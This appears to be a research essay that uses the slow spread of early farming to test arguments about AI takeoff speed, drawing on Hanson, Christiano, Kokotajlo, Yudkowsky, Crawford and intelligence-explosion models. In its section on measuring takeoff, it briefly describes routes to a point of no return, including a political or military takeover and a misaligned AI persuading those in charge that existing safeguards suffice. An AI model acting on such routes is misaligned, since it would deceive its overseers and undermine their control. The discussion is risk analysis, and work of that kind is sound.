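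4. That is a doubling only if *A* is at least about 1, which means that *r* is at most about 3. Keeping the small term *A*/*r*⁴ puts the limit at 2.97.

So the economy fails the test if the new sector at least roughly triples in *n* years. The table gives *n* for farming, and the equivalent doubling time for AI output when *n* is one year.

| Growth of new sector in *n* years | *n* for farming | AI doubling time if *n* is 1 year | New sector relative to old when the *n*-year doubling begins | Growth of total output in the previous 4*n* years | Result |
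|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1,200 years | 9.1 months | 2 | 2.9-fold | Slow |
| 3-fold | 1,440 years | 7.6 months | 1 | 1.98-fold | Fast, just |
| 4-fold | 1,820 years | 6 months | 0.5 | 1.5-fold | Fast |
| 10-fold | 3,020 years | 3.6 months | 0.125 | 1.1-fold | Fast |

Farming with a 909-year doubling time takes about 1,430 years to grow 2.97-fold, so the test fails for any *n* above roughly 1,400 years, although farming in this model grows at the same rate throughout. It fails because foraging output was constant, so there was no earlier doubling. Even if foraging output doubled every 224,000 years, as Hanson estimated, there would be an earlier doubling only if *n* were at least 56,000 years.

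The model easily accounts for the 6,000-year doubling after 10,000 BCE, since farming would have grown almost a hundredfold in that time, but not for the 1,000-year doubling after 4000 BCE. However, simple addition may be the wrong way to combine the sectors. With Hanson's CES power of 2.4, under which hunting and farming interfere with each other, the same calculation lowers the limit on *r* to about 2.15 and the limit on *n* to about 1,000 years. The doubling after 4000 BCE is then on the boundary. This result isn't independent support for the model, because Hanson fitted his power to De Long's series.

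### The same rule for AI

For AI, *n* is one year, the existing economy corresponds to foraging, and AI output corresponds to farming. If AI can fully replace human labour, takeoff is fast when AI output grows more than about threefold a year.

Christiano reached the same figure. If AI output triples every year, he reasoned, the economy first doubles within a single year when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output. In the four years before that, AI output grows from almost nothing to 100% of human output. This roughly doubles the total, and growth in human output brings it to slightly more than double, so takeoff barely counts as slow. If the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year, the limit on AI's yearly growth factor rises from 2.97 to about 3.2.

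That growth in the old economy is an important difference from early farming. In De Long's series without the adjustment for new goods, output doubles between 1950 and 1965, so any future doubling that takes four years or longer already has a precedent. Early farming had no comparably fast doubling before it, so even a doubling over several thousand years could fail the test.

The threefold rule also assumes that AI and human workers simply add to each other's output. If they are complements, so that each makes the other more productive, total output starts to rise earlier and takeoff is slower. With a CES power of 0.5 instead of 1, AI output would have to grow about 5.6-fold a year for takeoff to be fast. Christiano expects some complementarity, partly because AI systems may be able to do short tasks much earlier than long ones. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that this alone would make takeoff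 unambiguously slow. Others in the discussion thought complementarity would be too low to matter.

Christiano first put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30%. He later raised it to 40–50%, but almost all of that probability was on cases close to the boundary between slow and fast, and he put less than 10% on a much more abrupt jump. He thought AI output was already in the billions of dollars and more than tripling each year, and that the biggest question was how large AI revenue would get before AI became transformative. If it reached tens of trillions of dollars, he thought takeoff would very likely be slow. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, whether takeoff counted as slow would depend heavily on how one valued speculative investment in AI.

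Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and the contact for the AI Impacts check, put the chance of a fast takeoff by this definition at about 85%. He expects world output to double in a year or less once superintelligence exists. For takeoff to be slow, weaker systems would have to spread through the economy and double its output before then, and he thinks they may have only a few years to do so. World output would have to grow about 19% a year to double in four years, and it grew 3.4% in 2025, according to the World Bank.

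Neither forecast relies much on early farming, but the comparison removes one argument for a slow takeoff, that a fast one would be unlike anything in economic history. It doesn't show that AI output will grow more than threefold a year, which the simple model requires.

### Is world output the right measure?

Christiano chose world output because he considers it a good indicator of AI's other effects, including large military advantages. Kokotajlo objects that output is only loosely connected to those effects. He thinks the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger, is what matters for AI risk. Faster economic growth is an effect of new AI capabilities and may come years after them.

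He describes several ways the point of no return could come first. An AI system might cost a million dollars a day to run, which is too expensive to replace many workers but cheap for a political faction that wants an adviser. Rival governments might keep their best systems off the market. Speeding up the whole economy may require new products, factories and chip plants, while a political or military takeover might take less time. A misaligned system might not need to seize power openly if it could persuade those in charge that existing safeguards were good enough.

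Kokotajlo also describes how the two measures could diverge in either direction. If companies take years to deploy AI, growth might go from 3% a year to 300% without a period at 30%, even though the technology had advanced gradually and everyone had seen it coming. Or a government might suddenly build a human-level system that costs $10,000 an hour to run. That system could put the world past the point of no return even if the economy still doubled in four years before it doubled in one. He would rather judge takeoff by conditions before the point of no return, such as whether there were smaller failures to learn from, how many groups had advanced AI, and how worried people were.

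World output is also hard to measure when some goods become very cheap and others don't. If AI makes half of what people buy ten times cheaper, a further thousandfold drop in those prices adds little to measured output, because most of the remaining cost is in the other half.

*What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* avoids this problem by measuring the time between AI being able to do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy and being able to do all of them. Assuming AI can do all of them by 2100, it gives about a 25% chance that this takes less than a year and 50% that it takes less than three. Counting only tasks in AI research gives slower estimates, with about a 30% chance of less than three years. This measure can separate what AI can do from how widely people have deployed it, but there is no comparable series for the past.

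Kokotajlo uses European conquest as his historical example. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while world output still seemed to be on its old trend. Growth picked up strongly only around 1850. If AI resembles a much faster Industrial Revolution, he argues, the equivalent of those conquests could happen before anyone notices faster growth.

Christiano answered that growth in Europe was already unusual by 1700. In the figures he used, Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. The growth was visible in national figures, which he considers more reliable than world totals. Kokotajlo accepted that his example was weaker than he had thought and agreed that the leading countries' output is a better measure than world output. He still thinks the point of no return could come before growth speeds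 up.

Christiano also expects AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies. If companies can deploy a new system widely within months, it could raise output before a much better one replaces it. In that case, growth would still give some warning. Christiano and Kokotajlo therefore disagree mainly about how quickly people will put AI to use compared with how quickly AI improves, and we can learn little about that from early farming.

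## Which takeoff arguments does a gradual Neolithic weaken?

Arguments about AI takeoff draw on the distant past in at least five ways. Slow domestication can weaken only those that depend on farming having arrived quickly, and few do.

### Another growth mode

Hanson thinks only a handful of the thousands of large changes in the world economy were fundamental. New activities often grow much faster than the economy around them, but nearly all of them slow down as the size of that economy limits them. Very rarely, one keeps its pace until it makes up most of the economy, and the whole economy then grows at the new rate. Hanson treats these past cases as a sample and assumes that if a faster mode comes after industry, it will resemble the earlier ones in how much it speeds up growth and how much the economy grows before it begins.

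This argument requires slow growth before farming and much faster growth afterwards. It doesn't require a quick start, since in Hanson's model farming populations grow for several millennia before they affect the world total. Reversals, such as a village that stopped growing barley, also do little to weaken it. They lower the average growth rate of early farmers, but Hanson's rates are already averages over thousands of years.

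The order of events could weaken Hanson's argument more than the slow pace of the Neolithic does. If foragers at the end of the ice age commonly grew as fast as those of Wyoming and Colorado, farming less than doubled the growth rate. Most of the speed-up that Hanson credits to farming would have come earlier, with a warmer climate, which is no guide to what a new technology would do. Applying the smaller speed-up to his industrial mode gives the next mode a doubling time of about 3.4 years instead of a few weeks. But this objection relies on growth rates estimated by counting radiocarbon dates, and it would be just as serious if people had domesticated wheat in a century.

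Garfinkel prefers a looser version of the step account. In the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he suggests that growth was messy in each earlier era, but that a rough ceiling limited its speed. One would expect slow beginnings and abandoned fields in such an era. But this version leaves no steady growth rates to compare, so one can still expect the ceiling to rise again but cannot estimate from history by how much.

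### Growth that keeps accelerating

Roodman's curve and Christiano's view of history both have growth speeding up as the economy gets larger. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, agrees and, like Kremer, attributes the speedup to a feedback between people and ideas. In *This Can't Go On*, he points out that the growth we are used to, a few per cent a year, is close to the fastest in history and too fast to last much longer.

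The historical premise is that growth rose with size over a long period, including the millennia around the start of farming. Slow domestication is as consistent with this as with a sudden step in growth, so the main reason to doubt it is still the poor quality of the early population figures.

In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky asks how his case would change if better data ruled out steady acceleration. He would replace Roodman's projection with Hanson's, which also has growth exploding this century or not long after. Most standard growth models also predict explosive growth if machines take over both research and production, regardless of how fast the economy grew in 5000 BCE. Karnofsky also uses history to answer people who say that transformative AI would break a pattern of constant growth, and any past change in the growth rate is enough for that. He concludes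 that his arguments would be somewhat weaker but still about right.

However, someone who gives up the smooth curve for the step account because the early population figures are bad ends up relying more heavily on those figures. On a smooth curve, farming is only a small deviation, and an error of a thousand years in its date hardly matters. In the step account, farming is one of only two jumps in human history, and the estimate of its size comes from the same guesses about early population.

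Christiano's argument relies less on history, so almost no finding about early farming would undermine it. He told Garfinkel that extrapolating the past gives him "maybe, maybe not", and that he would still say so if he changed his mind on everything they disagreed about. He thinks even that answer is very different from the common assumption that the future will be like the recent past. He then looks at what is happening in the technology.

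### Farming as an abrupt jump

There are two versions of the claim that farming shows abrupt jumps happen, and the archaeology treats them very differently.

Archaeological evidence from cereals strongly undermines the story that somebody discovered how to grow food and life changed within a few generations. Popular accounts such as TheCollector's *Was the Neolithic Revolution Really a Revolution?* now stress gradual change and regional variety. This makes it harder to use farming as an example of a simple insight with sudden effects. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* sets out an argument of this kind about AI. If intelligence is conceptually simple, researchers might find it in one or a few steps, and each step might bring a huge improvement. Cereals are a poor precedent for that, since the genetic change was simple and whole regions still took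 millennia to complete it.

Legumes might be a better precedent than cereals, because Peleg, Abbo and Gopher think people had to find a freely germinating mutant before they could farm legumes, and that would be a threshold. But there are fewer legume remains than cereal remains to study.

In the other version, the jump was in the growth of world population and output. AI Impacts measures a technological discontinuity by how many years of earlier progress it would have taken to make the same gain. It reports that single advances equal to more than ten years of earlier progress are rare, and it had verified about five. By Kremer's figures, the world's population grew from 5 million to 14 million between 5000 and 3000 BCE. That increase would have taken about 23,000 years at the growth rate of the previous five thousand years, and some 330,000 years at Hanson's rate for foragers.

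Those numbers are enormous beside AI Impacts' ten years, but the comparison isn't quite fair. AI Impacts was looking at single advances, while the growth after 5000 BCE came from many fields, herds and migrations. Farming was gradual in that no single step was large, but abrupt in that the combined growth soon far exceeded the old trend. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* makes the same point about world output over the last 10,000 years, which can be called continuous because it follows a single curve, or discontinuous because industrial growth was sudden on a scale of millennia. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* observes that the face of Everest is also gradual and continuous, yet dangerous to ski down.

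Farming's slow start gives some support to people who expect a slow AI takeoff. Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a merely very powerful one, which will already have transformed the world. Farming did have weaker forerunners. People harvested and tended wild cereals for centuries, then grew crops that were only partly domesticated.

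Those forerunners may have had little effect. In Hanson's fit, world growth had hardly begun to change by the time the cereals of southwest Asia were almost fully domesticated. This fits the view opposing Christiano's, that a forerunner can contain most of a technology and have little of its impact. It is also fair to reply, in Christiano's defense, that the crops had not yet spread, and that they raised output in proportion to their spread.

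### Big transitions take a long time

Jason Crawford, the founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, draws the opposite lesson from farming. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, and farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years later. Engines had to become more efficient, lighter and able to turn a wheel before they could do most jobs. Electric motors took about fifty years to transform factories, partly because owners had to redesign the whole building around them. Railways at first increased demand for horses to carry goods to and from them, and the Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* (2024) quotes an American census report from 1860 on an "extraordinary increase in the number of horses". Since farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries, Crawford guesses that AI will take decades.

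Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* attributes a similar timescale to the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and says that before ChatGPT, most people would have considered decades quite fast.

Crawford thinks sustained double-digit growth is plausible, but argues that the transition will be slow because any new age begins with the tools and habits of the old one.

Crawford's argument in *AI can dramatically expand human agency* (2025) doesn't depend on slow domestication, even though that seems to support it. He uses the spread of farming, which moved at about one kilometre a year. That roughly agrees with the archaeological dates, since farming took about 2,500 years to get from southeastern Europe to Britain, some 2,500 kilometres away. The people who spread farming mostly carried crops that were already domesticated, so even if the plants had evolved in a single century,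 farming would still have needed thousands of years to cross Europe at that speed.

Crawford does have to assume that the length of past transitions in calendar years is a guide to the next one. But he also observes that each transition was faster than the last, so the forecast depends on how one projects that acceleration. The table applies three simple rules to Hanson's figure of 430 years for the switch to industry. It takes the present doubling time of world output to be 19 years, as it was between 2000 and 2019. For the switch to farming, it uses first Hanson's 2,400 years and then 6,000 years, roughly how long southwest Asia took to go from mobile foraging to settled farming and herding.

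| Rule for projecting the next transition | If farming took 2,400 years | If farming took 6,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Length falls by the same factor again | 77 years | 31 years |
| Same share of the old doubling time as the switch to farming | 11 weeks | 6 months |
| Same share of the old doubling time as the switch to industry | 9 years | 9 years |

None of these figures should be taken as a forecast. In the top row, oddly, a slower Neolithic implies a faster next transition, because the fall from 6,000 years to 430 is steeper than the fall from 2,400 to 430. A slower Neolithic therefore makes it harder to argue from "they took a long time" and "each was faster than the last" to a next transition lasting many decades. The other two rows measure each transition against the pace of the economy in which it began, and by that standard the switch to farming was quick whether it took 2,400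 years or 6,000.

The length of a transition also depends on the endpoint chosen. Crawford puts the end in the early twentieth century, when engines had replaced horses on farms, but Britain's growth rate had already doubled by the early 1800s. If takeoff means a change in the growth rate, Crawford's endpoint is too late.

### Humans and the other apes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects a much more sudden takeoff than Christiano does, makes little use of economic history. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written commentary and debate, he says he mainly expects growth to stay around 5% a year until an AI abruptly kills everyone, so world output would never accelerate. If he is right, we can't learn much about what will happen from either the steps or the smooth curve.

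Yudkowsky's historical example is human evolution. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design but less than 10% of the human impact on the world.

1. Natural selection works by adding a modest number of genes at a time to a creature that already functions.
2. It shaped human brains for tasks like chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other people.
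3. The same brains turned out to be able to do physics, chemistry and metallurgy, and eventually to build nuclear power plants, with no further change in their biology.
4. So there are places in the space of possible minds where a small change in design brings a very large gain in what the mind can do.
5. AI developers may come upon such a place, and the system just before it need not have had much effect on the world.

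Christiano accepts that humans pulled away from other apes quickly, but he disputes what this shows about intelligence. Evolution selects for the number of surviving offspring and improves that steadily, while other traits can change very fast as a side effect. It did not select chimpanzees for skill at science or technology. AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful all along, so Christiano expects a system slightly worse than a human-level one to be slightly less useful, rather than as limited as a chimpanzee.

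He also makes a point about probability. Suppose we had thought there was a one-in-three chance that evolution's indifference to usefulness would produce a sudden leap even if intelligence improves smoothly. If intelligence is inherently jumpy, the chance of a leap was at most 100%. Seeing the leap can therefore at most triple the odds that intelligence is jumpy. The more plausible Christiano's explanation was beforehand, the less we can learn from comparing apes with humans.

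Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance. He says Christiano has shown that the circumstances were different and then gone back to assuming that progress is smooth by default. Whatever evolution was selecting for, Yudkowsky argues, it produced a small change that opened up a huge range of abilities, so such changes exist. He grants that AI might develop differently. In 2021 he thought systems such as GPT-3 had a broad but shallow generality, and that this kind of training might follow a somewhat smoother path. He objected only to treating smoothness as the safe assumption.

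A simple model shows how a leap could come from steady improvement. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, and the skill dies out at the first failure. On average it lasts for 1/(1 − *p*) attempts. Raising *p* from 90% to 95% doubles that from 10 to 20, and raising it to 99% makes it 100. A species whose copying slowly got better would therefore start to accumulate culture rather suddenly. If something like this happened, the leap depended on groups as much as on individual brains. AI Impacts similarly objects that the human advantage may come less from individual intelligence than from language and other ways of sharing discoveries. It currently considers the argument weak, but thinks further research on how individual humans compare with apes could make it compelling.

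Christiano's reply is a strong objection to predicting AI takeoff directly from the evolutionary leap from apes to humans. It doesn't show that human-directed research avoids such leaps, because developers can only optimise for the kinds of usefulness they know how to measure. The evidence from evolution raises the chance of a sudden takeoff, but nobody has estimated well by how much.

Early farming has almost no bearing on any of this, because the evolutionary split happened millions of years before anyone farmed. If anything, the long gap between modern human brains and farming raises the question of which timescale to use. Hanson's figures give about half a million people around 750,000 BCE and about 4 million in 10,000 BCE, which is only three doublings in some 740,000 years. Judged by world population, the change in brains had hardly mattered by then, but on an evolutionary timescale,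 farms and cities followed it almost at once.

Cereals offer a loose parallel to the dispute. People harvesting wild wheat were not breeding it for tough ears, and the trait spread over millennia as a by-product. When Luther Burbank deliberately selected camas for large bulbs, he got them in two generations. Aiming at a trait can therefore make progress much faster, but Christiano's argument needs it to make progress smoother, and these examples don't show that.

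### What reversals do to a forecast

The transition was slow, and in some places it also reversed. The reversals raise a separate problem for several of these arguments, which treat the move to farming as inevitable and foreseeable.

Roodman's model is the clearest example of one in which takeoff is nearly inevitable. When Roodman ran it forward from 10,000 BCE, the date of takeoff varied by thousands of years, with a median of 1527, but the chance that growth would never take off was about one in 100 million. Random downturns in the model can delay takeoff but almost never prevent it, because the model has a single world economy whose size always feeds back into its growth.

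The archaeological record supports that confidence much better for the world as a whole than for any particular people. Farming began separately in several regions, which suggests it was likely to begin somewhere. But the camas harvesters of the Pend Oreille Valley never became farmers. The Yurok of northern California grew tobacco and knew about maize, according to Dawn of Somethings' *The "agricultural revolution" was slow and reversible*, yet kept gathering acorns. In Britain, people gave up cereals after centuries of growing them.

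Competition joins these two levels, since the communities that kept farming tended to outnumber those that stopped. Yudkowsky similarly says that if one AI developer backs off because its system looks dangerous, another will go ahead. The Neolithic gives this some support, but a community could hold out for thousands of years, as the camas harvesters did, if no farming population was near enough to displace it. AI developers can all reach one another's markets, which makes holding out alone harder, though they can also negotiate in a way that scattered villages could not.

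The second problem is that the early stages of a trend can mislead about what follows. At Ohalo II, 36% of the barley scars were of the domestic type. If someone there had been sowing barley, and selection had been as strong as Hillman and Davies thought possible, the crop would have been almost entirely non-shattering in about another century. Instead, domesticated cereals took some twelve thousand years to appear. At Chogha Golan, the long and trendless use of wild barley would have suggested that domestication wasn't coming, but domesticated emmer followed.

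The growth rate would have been no easier to measure. In Hanson's farming mode, population grows about 8% a century. Suppose that harvests, disease and migration also push a region's population up or down by about 20% in a typical century, independently of the century before. Growth accumulates in proportion to time, but the random swings accumulate only with the square root of time, so growth would take about 27 centuries to reach twice the typical size of the accumulated swings. With 10% swings, it would take about seven. Declines of 30 to 60% in early farming Europe suggest that 20% a century isn't excessive.

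So a slow start gives early warning only to somebody who knows what to measure and has a very long record of it. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports a similar argument from Yudkowsky, that progress can look gradual in hindsight, once we know which quantity to graph, without looking gradual to the people living through it. For example, the share of rough scars on burnt chaff meant nothing to the people who left the chaff, and we look at it only because we know that wheat became a domesticated crop.

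This lesson carries over to AI only in part. A sector that triples its sales every year, as Christiano believed AI companies were doing, stands out from the noise within a year or two. It is harder to tell whether the sector will keep growing. On that question, Hanson's ratios matter less than his remark that nearly all fast-growing activities slow down before they change the growth of the whole economy. Plants that people tended for a while and then neglected left few remains, so the crops we know about are mostly the successes. A forecaster who learns about early stages only from wheat, barley and rice will be too ready to believe that an early stage will develop further.

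### Are two cases enough for a base rate?

Hanson's argument and the fallback Karnofsky would use both rest on two jumps in human history. A natural objection is that two events are too few to estimate a frequency. Garfinkel puts the odds of another jump at better than even, but says this estimate depends on one's prior assumptions.

Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to turn a short record into a probability. If something has happened in *s* out of *n* trials, the rule gives it a chance of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) on the next trial. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, found severe problems with using this rule to forecast human-level AI. He replaced it with a family of rules that require the forecaster to state, among other things, what counts as a trial, when the counting starts and how likely success was on the first trial.

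The same choices determine how strongly two past jumps in growth predict another. The table uses Laplace's rule to estimate the chance of at least one more jump in the next hundred years. When each trial is a doubling of world output, the table assumes five doublings in that time, roughly the pace since 2000. The last column excludes farming, leaving industry as the only past jump.

| What counts as a trial | Trials so far | Chance with two past jumps | Chance with one |
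|---|---|---|---|
| A century since 10,000 BCE | 120 | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| A doubling of output since 10,000 BCE | 16 | 56% | 41% |
| A doubling of output since 2,000,000 BCE, by Hanson's fit | 26 | 41% | 29% |

Removing farming from the record lowers the chance by about a quarter to a third, but counting doublings instead of centuries raises it more than twentyfold. Christiano and Garfinkel disagreed about this question of how to weight different periods of history, and two events are too few to settle it.

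The small-sample objection therefore holds against any particular percentage, but it is less damaging to the weaker claim that another jump is possible. The Industrial Revolution alone shows that the world economy's growth rate can change a great deal, however gradual the Neolithic transition was.

Counting finished growth modes as trials overstates the evidence that industry will give way to a faster mode. We call a mode finished only when a faster one has replaced it, so the count could never include a failure. Foraging and farming therefore count as two successes in two trials, and Laplace's rule then puts the chance that industry will also give way to a faster mode at three in four.

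The separate origins of farming might offer a larger sample. Southwest Asia, China and eastern North America each developed farming largely on their own, so one can check whether faster growth followed in each place. The results so far are mixed, with growth coming after domestication in some places and before it in others. These cases also share a warming climate, which makes them less independent than they look. Industrialization can't be checked the same way, because it began only once, in Britain, and every later case borrowed from it.

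## Does the slowness of early farming say anything about the speed of AI?

Crawford's case for a slow AI transition treats the length of earlier transitions as a guide to the next one. This argument works only if the things that slowed farming would also slow AI. Some of those things came from the biology of cereals and people and have no close equivalent in software. Others, such as the time it takes to build things and reorganise work, still apply.

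### What held farming back

Cereals allowed only one round of selection a year. Selection was also weak and probably unintended, and wild plants kept mixing with the crop. At the peak rate estimated for Yangtze rice, non-shattering plants would have needed about 3,100 harvests to take over, which is about 3,100 years at one harvest a year but only eight and a half years at one a day.

Growers also had no way to write down what they learned, so a useful practice lasted only as long as people kept teaching it. The earliest known writing, from Mesopotamia, dates to about 3300 BCE, some three thousand years after non-shattering ears had become the norm across the Fertile Crescent. Nobody can measure how much the lack of writing slowed domestication.

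Farming then had to spread over land, and it crossed Europe at about one kilometre a year. A standard formula from population biology shows why it was so slow. The frontier moves at *d*√(*g*/*T*), where *d* is the typical distance between where people are born and where they raise children, *g* is the yearly growth rate at the frontier, and *T* is the length of a generation. If people settle 50 kilometres from home, the frontier population grows by 1% a year and a generation lasts 25 years, farming advances one kilometre a year. With the same growth rate and generation length, people would have had to settle 500 kilometres from home for farming to spread ten times as fast.

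Human reproduction also limited growth, since even the highest birth rates that Bocquet-Appel inferred would have doubled a population only about every twenty years. Better crops could eventually lead to more inventors, but only after more children had been born and grown up.

### Which of these limits apply to AI

| What slowed farming | Nearest equivalent for AI | How much of the limit remains |
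|---|---|---|
| One harvest a year | Training runs of three months or more | Some, though developers can improve a model between long runs |
| Weak, unintended selection | Engineers search for improvements and test them | Little, where results are easy to score |
| Wild pollen and seed | Nothing close | None |
| Skills that lasted only while people taught them | Code and trained models, which developers can copy exactly | Almost none |
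| Children who took years to grow up | New copies of a model | None for AI workers, until chips run out |
| Farmers settling new land | Firms reorganising their work around AI | Much of it |
| Clearing forest and breaking ground | Building chip plants, data centres and power supplies | Much of it |

The figure for training runs comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include academics and staff of AI companies. The paper separates software improvements, which a developer can use in its own research almost at once, from hardware improvements, which depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. Spending more can shorten those cycles only so much. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, has committed roughly $800 billion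 to computing power and will need more.

Deliberate search helps more in some fields than in others. In mathematics and coding, a model can make many attempts and learn from the ones that pass a check. In biology, the feedback may come from experiments that are slow, noisy and expensive. Chan and colleagues consider it an open question how widely the quick method will work.

Early farmers' crops kept mixing with wild plants, but copying an AI model creates the opposite difficulty, because the copies are too much alike. Phil Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, describes this problem with AI copies in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). A hundred copies of Einstein might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Trammell expects that developers will eventually be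 able to make AI teams more varied.

### The case for rapid feedback

Chan and colleagues worry that AI systems could do AI research and produce better AI systems, which would then do research even faster. They call this an intelligence explosion if it compresses years of progress into months or less. Better software alone could cause one, without new chips. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading developer's existing computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

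Ideas get harder to find, though, so the extra researchers might achieve less and less. Whether they do enough to offset this depends on the returns to research effort, *r*. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles software quality *r* times. Progress fades if *r* is below 1, continues at a steady rate if it is exactly 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

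In the simple model, the exponent *B* in the equation for long-run growth equals 1 − 1/*r*, so an *r* of 1.2 to 1.9 corresponds to a *B* of about 0.17 to 0.47. Roodman's estimate for the world economy was 0.55, so the feedback in AI software is, if anything, weaker per doubling than the feedback he found in history. The table shows where the difference in speed comes from. It leaves out random shocks and uses a starting pace for AI software calculated from the year and a half, with *r* at 1.5.

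| | Doubling time at the start | Reduction in doubling time with each doubling | Time until growth is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming economy, at Hanson's rate | 909 years | 32% | About 2,100 years |
| World economy, at its 2000–2019 rate | 19 years | 32% | About 45 years |
| AI software after full automation | 4.6 months | 21% | 1.5 years |

AI software would start with a doubling time about a fiftieth of the world economy's, which accounts for nearly all the difference in the last column. The length of the farming era is therefore weak evidence about how long an AI feedback loop would take, even if the same kind of equation describes both.

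The length of a training run may matter more. Seven months into the scenario in the last row, software would be doubling in less than three months, which is how long a big training run can take. After that, each run would have to deliver more than one doubling, or developers would have to make gains without starting a new run. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, thought such workarounds were possible. Developers can keep improving a model they have already trained, and more efficient training gets a model to a given level sooner. Chan and colleagues say it isn't clear how far these methods can go.

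Toby Ord examines this limit in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He calls the time each round of the feedback loop takes the generation time. If it has a fixed minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit into a year, and each produces a finite gain. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't reach infinity on a definite date. That would require the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero. Ord is writing about AI, but cereals are an extreme case of a fixed generation time, since no improvement in wheat ever produced a second harvest from the same sowing.

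Trammell objects that only so many researchers can usefully work at once. The usual models assume that adding researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. But no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because somebody has to design, install and test each change before the next. Experiments in AI also contain steps that must wait for earlier steps, and a million AI researchers could all contribute only if there were enough useful work to divide among them.

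The outcome then depends on how fast the tools for dividing up research improve. If they keep pace with the number of AI researchers, the usual prediction holds. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology as a whole, the explosion comes later. If they only support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Trammell thinks automation will probably still produce an explosion. He also thinks nobody can forecast its timing from past data on research effort and results, because human research teams have seldom grown fast enough to hit this limit.

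In early farming, a thousand villages sowing wheat would have produced more mutations than one village, but the wheat in every village still ripened only once a year.

A shortage of computing power for experiments could also stop the loop. Researchers don't know whether testing an idea takes proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow. If it does, Chan and colleagues say, the limited evidence suggests that software alone can't cause an explosion. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* estimates a roughly 60% chance that software improvements will compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a roughly 20% chance that they will compress more than ten. The Forethought researchers call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

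### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they distinguish three stages, which are inventing AI methods, building products that use them, and people adopting those products. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit and that the economic effects come only when the products spread through the economy. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but remained under human control.

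This argument doesn't need early farming, which is a poor example for it. A factory owner who bought an electric motor got a machine that already worked, but the first growers' crops were still evolving in their fields. The spread of farming into Europe is a closer parallel because the crops were already domesticated. Even there, people had to carry seed and raise children on new land, which is very different from a company deciding whether to buy software.

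AI research is also an unusual case of adoption, because the developers use the tools they build. Chan and colleagues think AI companies may automate their own research before most other work, because it is mainly digital, it has clear measures of success, and the companies have unmatched data on how they do it. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that hospitals and law firms will adopt AI slowly, even if AI research speeds up within a year or two.

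In September 2026, Narayanan responded to an Anthropic chart that showed AI taking over more of the company's research. He questioned whether automating research tasks makes research progress faster. AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies, he wrote, yet they still need engineers, they release products only moderately faster, and it isn't clear that users are better off. He expects the same in research. People can hand AI the tasks they can specify, but they still have to do the work between tasks, which is essential and hard to specify.

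By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software, according to the company's *When AI builds itself* (2026), and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that reviewing the code then became the bottleneck. By Amdahl's law, if a task takes up a fraction *f* of a job and becomes instantaneous, the whole job goes at most 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. An engineer who spent half the day writing code could therefore get at most twice as much done, even if AI wrote the code instantly.

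The same arithmetic explains why cotton machinery barely raised British growth at first. Finding food, by contrast, was most of what people did, so a real improvement in it would have affected almost everything.

### Measurements from 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has made the most direct measurement so far. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. METR compared the growth of benchmark scores since October 2025 with their growth in the previous year and a half.

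Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures.

- Scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9.
- Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.
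- METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute, the amount of computation that goes into training, isn't the cause.
- The scores cover well-specified tasks. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

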